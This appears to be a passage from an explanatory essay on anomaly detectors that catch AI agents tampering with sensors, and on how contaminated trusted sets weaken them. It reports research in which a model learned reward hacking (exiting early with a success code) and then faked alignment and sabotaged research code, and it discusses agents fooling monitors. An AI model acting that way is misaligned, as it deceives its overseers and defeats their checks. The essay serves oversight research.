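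A smaller trusted set could reduce contamination, because an overseer could spend far more time checking each example. In one of their separate tests, which kept the trusted set clean, 50 trusted images were enough for the best-matching-class version to score 0.988. However, 50 episodes of a complex task might not cover all the ways of succeeding at it, and the test also used a second set of clean examples that was much larger.

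### When one per cent is too much

Other detectors are far more fragile. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors to learn normal operation from about 277,000 clean sensor readings from a water treatment testbed. They then mixed in readings taken during attacks, adding between 1% and 10% of the number of clean readings.

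The contamination tests measured performance by the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are real. The table shows seven of the detectors, with the largest drop in F1 for each in any of the tests.

| Detector | What it looks at | F1 with clean data | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Errors in reconstructing 30 consecutive readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
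| Local outlier factor | How crowded a reading's neighbourhood is | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to 10 neighbouring readings | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest reading | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Principal components | Errors in reconstructing a reading from the main patterns | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Histograms | How unusual each sensor's value is | 0.77 | 0.01 |
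| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The detectors that were best with clean data were among the worst with contaminated data. Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack readings reduced the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.85 to 0.34 and the angle-based detector's from 0.87 to 0.31. By comparison, a detector that raised an alarm at every reading would score 0.22, because about 12% of the test readings came from attacks. Keenan and colleagues' results show a milder form of this pattern, since their best version with a clean set was the worst at 5% contamination.

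The differences make sense given how the detectors work. The nearest-neighbour detector treats a reading as normal if the training data contains at least five similar readings. Five are enough whether the set contains a thousand readings or a million, so the detector behaves much like Xu's whitelist, and the number of tampered episodes matters more than their share. The histogram and principal-component detectors summarise the whole dataset, and a small tampered minority barely changes the summary. They are closer to Christiano's procedure, in which a reason has to be common enough to count as normal.

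Johnston and colleagues also used the local outlier factor, in detectors that read a model's internal activity. For both models, it was part of their best detector trained only on the trusted set. But they measured it only with a clean trusted set, so an overseer who relied on their results could choose a detector that fails badly once a few tampered episodes get in. A better test would be to add known tampered episodes to the trusted set at several rates and see how quickly each detector gets worse.

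Other details of the study limit how far its results generalize. Ozbek and colleagues note that their random split could put readings from adjacent moments in both the training and test data. An attack reading added to the training data may therefore have been almost identical to one in the test data, which would make contamination look especially harmful to detectors that compare neighbours. An agent that keeps using the same trick could produce a similar effect, but one that varies its tricks might not.

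In another respect, the study was probably too favourable to the detectors. The researchers set each detector's alarm threshold using a separate set of correctly labelled readings that included attacks. An overseer of AI agents may have no such set, and any mistake in the trusted episodes could affect the threshold as well.

How the training set was contaminated also mattered. When the researchers added the attack readings closest to the average normal state, low contamination rates often did less damage, but by 10% the damage was severe for several of the detectors that compare neighbours. Adding a small amount of random noise to normal readings did little harm. A contamination rate from an audit therefore isn't enough to predict how a detector will perform.

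### Training an agent on tampered episodes

Developers may also use the episodes to train an agent, either by imitation or by rewarding the behaviour that led to good readings. Roger and colleagues think some tampering is acceptable here. They aim to avoid rewarding it systematically, and they accept some failures as long as detectors learn from them and eventually reduce the failure rate to zero. That is reasonable if an agent that learns to tamper in one kind of task just keeps tampering in the same way until someone corrects it.

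Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) gives reason to doubt that the damage stays so limited. The researchers took a pretrained model, gave it information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, and trained it by reinforcement learning in real environments they knew were vulnerable. One trick was to end a program early with an exit code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests, for example by pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code.

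Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. An overseer who tested the retrained model only in chat could therefore wrongly conclude that the tampered episodes had done no lasting harm.

The experiment doesn't establish a safe contamination rate, because the model had learned to cheat routinely, which is very different from training once on a fixed set with one tampered episode in a hundred. But it suggests that an overseer should allow less tampering in episodes used to train an agent than in episodes used only as a reference for a detector. The detector will miss any trick it has learned to accept, but learning to use a trick may change an agent in ways that nobody was checking for.

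The harm a tampered episode does can also depend on whether the agent's instructions allowed the tampering. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour no longer spread to other situations. A developer who receives a set for training would therefore need a record of the instructions as well as an estimate of the contamination rate.

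## Extending the set to new situations

An overseer can keep a dataset clean by limiting it to simple episodes. The vault's owner could collect data from 10,000 nights when nobody came near the diamond, and be almost certain that nobody tampered with anything. But the owner needs a detector for the nights when somebody does come, and this dataset contains no examples of the diamond staying in place during an attempted robbery.

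In his Alignment Research Center post on mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano describes three routes by which the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries but a clever defence stops them, or someone steals it and tampers with the sensors. His detector flags any route that the explanation of the set can leave out without exceeding the overseer's tolerance. If the set contains no robberies, the explanation can leave out both the defence and the tampering, so the detector flags both. The table shows the verdicts for three invented sets at a tolerance of 1%.

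| Route to a good reading | Quiet nights only | Robberies, no tampering | Robberies and tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 100%, pass | 70%, pass | 68%, pass |
| A clever defence stops the robber | 0%, flag | 30%, pass | 29%, pass |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0%, flag | 0%, flag | 3%, pass |

Only the middle set leads to the right verdicts. Christiano warns that with the first set, anomaly detection may work "too well" and flag a creative defence as readily as tampering. Xu described the same problem to Filan. If no robber ever appeared in training, building a wall and hacking the sensors are both new, so the detector flags both and the agent can do almost nothing.

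Christiano thinks a detector with this fault would still be worth having. An agent restricted to familiar mechanisms could outperform people and carry out plans that nobody understands, provided the diamond appeared on camera in the usual way. Flagging everything unfamiliar for people to review may also be acceptable if the aim is to catch an agent that behaved well in training and later turns on its developers. But he considers it absolutely necessary that a method for eliciting latent knowledge work in new situations.

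### Nanobots and chess

In Matolcsi's example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, which did not appear in any earlier episode. The agent builds its own swarm and shoots down the nanobots that have grabbed the diamond, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define the normal reason so that it includes this rescue, with its novel physics, and still excludes tampering.

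Filan's chess game against the devil raises the same difficulty. Xu conceded that winning at chess is "probably a different mechanism" from building a wall, and said that this was the central problem. He suggested leaving the agent's planning out of the comparison. That removes the agent's thinking about chess, but the game itself is still one of the events that keep the diamond safe.

The overseer therefore has to compare only the last part of the chain, from the safe diamond to the readings, which is what Christiano's method with two sensors tries to do. If it worked, it would accept both the nanobots and the chess game. The method depends on the predictor using the same calculation in old and new situations to work out whether the diamond is safe. Roger and colleagues point out that the calculation might have an entirely different structure in the untrusted episodes, leaving nothing shared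 for a detector to find. A rescue that relies on new physics seems a likely case of this.

### How common the false alarms would be

According to Matolcsi, his former colleagues agreed that some unexpected good outcomes would set off false alarms. He expected this to happen constantly, whenever a robber used a somewhat different drill. He had the impression that the others thought only something more outlandish would cause a false alarm. He isn't sure the disagreement is meaningful, because nobody has a working algorithm or an idea of what one would look like.

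Xu gave Filan a reason to expect fewer alarms. Almost every input to a large model is new in some respect, and the model handles it by applying general forms of reasoning. A model that has learned to add can use the same procedure on larger numbers than it has seen. A predictor that has learned how steel resists a drill might use the same calculation for a new drill.

Xu also gave a reason to expect more false alarms when the training set is narrow. One way to catch an agent that is waiting for a particular day is to flag any change in something that stayed constant throughout training. But many harmless things stay constant too, such as the year, so the first episode of a new year would raise an alarm. A narrow set has more of these accidental constants, and the overseer may not know what they are.

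Experiments with simple detectors show how this can happen. Johnston and colleagues took their trusted examples from the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested on the hardest quarter. In the questions about city populations, the right answer was "true" for all the easy questions and for none of the hard ones that the model was supposed to answer correctly. This unintended pattern may partly explain why their best detector for Llama did little better than chance on those questions.

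Roger and colleagues made their trusted stories deliberately narrow, with simple language and fewer kinds of plot. Probes they trained on these stories scored well below 0.5 on the rest, so they rated fake successes above real ones more often than not. Relying on a detector trained on a narrow clean set can therefore be worse than having no detector.

An earlier experiment with the same kind of question-answering models gave more hopeful results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), researchers fitted a detector to easy questions that a model answered truthfully, and tested whether it could tell truthful from untruthful contexts on hard ones. The detector scored each example by its distance from the average easy example:

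√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here *x* is a list of measurements of the model's internal activity on the new example, *μ* is the average of those measurements over the easy examples, and Σ describes how the measurements vary together across the easy examples. A deviation therefore counts for more in a direction where the easy examples vary little. The average AUROC was about 0.94, although this version of the task still had the giveaway names Alice and Bob.

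However, AUROC measures only whether the detector ranks tampered episodes above honest ones. Suppose honest easy episodes score between 0 and 10, honest hard ones between 20 and 30, and tampered hard ones between 30 and 40. The AUROC on the hard episodes is 1, but an overseer who sets the alarm at 10, because nothing in the clean set scored higher, will flag every hard episode. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that choosing a threshold may be difficult when the detector has been given only easy examples and has to accept honest hard ones. High AUROCs in these experiments therefore don't settle the disagreement about false alarms.

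### Diverse and clean

The obvious remedy is to add robberies and clever defences to the set. But Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to have a training set that is diverse enough and also clean enough to contain no misaligned behaviour from the AI. He makes this remark about agents that may already be taking small, invisible subversive actions during training, and he sees a similar problem with sensor tampering. Applied to the vault, the argument would be:

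1. To avoid false alarms, the set must contain the kinds of success that the overseer will later want to accept.
2. Only a capable agent can produce some of those successes.
3. Nobody can certify that a capable agent's episodes are free of tampering.

The second premise, which links diversity to capable agents, is only partly true, because an overseer can vary the situations without using an agent. The vault's owner could hire actors to attack the vault with many kinds of drill, have guards stop them, and get a jeweller to examine the diamond afterwards. That would deal with Matolcsi's drill. But the actors would all follow the owner's rules and leave the cameras alone, which would create new accidental constants. The guards also can't supply a defence that no person would think of.

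Simulation can weaken the third premise. In a simulated vault, the overseer can read the diamond's position from the program's memory. They can then discard every episode in which the diamond is gone without having to recognise the trick, however capable the agent was. They can also restore the simulation to its state at the end of an episode, delete the diamond and check whether each sensor reports the loss. If a picture of the diamond is hanging over the lens, the camera will still show a diamond, and the overseer can discard that episode too.

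Robberies are easy to simulate. In the vault programs that Roger and colleagues wrote, every episode gives a robber three to five actions and a protector one to four. In the toy grid world from Christiano's Alignment Research Center post, a robber wakes up after 200 steps and tries to push the diamond off the edge, and a good plan traps him first.

A simulation covers only what its makers know how to simulate, so it can't include nanobots based on undiscovered physics. Roger and colleagues call the vault programs their least realistic dataset and warn that a technique might succeed there by using patterns that don't occur in more realistic data. The simulator must also store the outcome. It stores the diamond's position, but no variable in a computer records whether a program does what its users need or whether a piece of research is good. The stored state is also a sensor, so the agent must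 have no way to tamper with it.

Matolcsi's claim therefore seems too strong for the new drill and about right for the nanobots. Many tasks that people can simulate roughly fall between those cases. For these tasks, whether the claim holds depends on whether the predictor handles simulated and real episodes the same way.

### Growing the set in stages

An overseer who can't build a diverse set all at once could start with a small clean one and extend it. Xu described a procedure like this to Filan. People inspect whatever Xu's whitelist detector flags, add it to the whitelist if it is harmless, and continue. Xu thinks this could work if the world doesn't change too fast and people can take their time.

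Xu suggested something similar for new sensors. A detector that the overseer built with five cameras ignores a sixth, so the overseer needs a new clean set that covers all six. They might use the first five cameras to check the outcomes in this set, though Xu said he hadn't thought this through. But a trick that fools all six cameras would enter the new set as a success.

In Xu's procedure, people inspect each addition. Letting the detector decide which new episodes to admit, then retraining it on the larger set, would take much less work. In an invented example, the overseer starts with 10,000 clean episodes and adds to them in two rounds, the second with episodes from a stronger agent. The detector wrongly rejects 2% of honest episodes in both rounds.

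| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Good-looking candidates | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tampered candidates | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of these that the detector catches | 90% | 70% |
| Tampered episodes admitted | 50 | 300 |
| Honest episodes rejected | 190 | 180 |
| Honest episodes admitted | 9,310 | 8,820 |
| Size of the combined set | 19,360 | 28,480 |
| Contamination rate of the combined set | 0.26% | 1.2% |

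The combined rate makes the result look better than it is, because the original 10,000 episodes dilute it. Among the episodes admitted in the second round, 3.3% are fake, and these second-round episodes are the overseer's only examples of what the stronger agent does.

The contamination rate climbs this much because the stronger agent tampers more often and the detector misses more of it. If every round were like the first, the rate would level off at about 0.53%, the rate among that round's new episodes. To keep the combined set at 0.26% in round two, the detector would have to catch almost 98% of the tampering. Retraining the detector could instead make it worse at catching earlier kinds of tampering, because the 50 fakes from round one are now among the examples it learns to treat as normal.

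The overseer can't tell from the detector's output that this is happening. The detector flags 640 episodes in round one and 880 in round two. If the overseer assumes that the detector still catches 90% of tampering and wrongly rejects 2% of honest episodes, 880 flags imply about 773 tampered candidates, of which the detector missed 77. The overseer would then estimate the contamination rate of the combined set at about 0.45%, when the true rate is 1.2%.

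The set may also grow without becoming much more diverse. The detector admits episodes that resemble those already in the set, so it is likely to reject the unusual honest successes that the overseer wanted. Someone then has to look for them among the rejected episodes. At one working day per episode, an engineer would need about two and a half years to check the 640 flagged in round one. If the engineer mistakenly cleared a tenth of the 450 fakes among them, 45 more would enter the set, nearly doubling the number of fakes in it.

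Another option is to show the detector new episodes without treating them as trusted. Johnston and colleagues did this with their unlabelled test questions, and compared it to improving a detector gradually as bad behaviour turns up. Their best detector of this type finds the direction in which the model's internal activity varies far more on the new examples than on the trusted ones. This approach keeps fakes out of the trusted set. But if the biggest difference between the new vault episodes is the type of drill, the detector could separate them by drill type instead of by whether they were tampered with.

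To stop the drift, the overseer needs evidence in every round that doesn't come from the detector. The most direct way to get it is to audit a random sample of the newly admitted episodes with a check such as the jeweller's. In round two, auditors who recognise every fake would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100. If they recognise only one fake in ten, the chance falls to 28%. The overseer also needs a new estimate of how much tampering the detector catches, based on tampering by the stronger agent, perhaps in a simulation that records the true outcome. Test cases left over from round one might still give 90% even if the detector catches less of the stronger agent's tampering.

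If the audit finds a fake, the overseer should hold back the whole batch, not just that episode, and must not retrain the detector on the batch until they know how the fake got in. An AI auditor trained on the combined set can't provide the independent check, because it may have learned to accept the same fakes.
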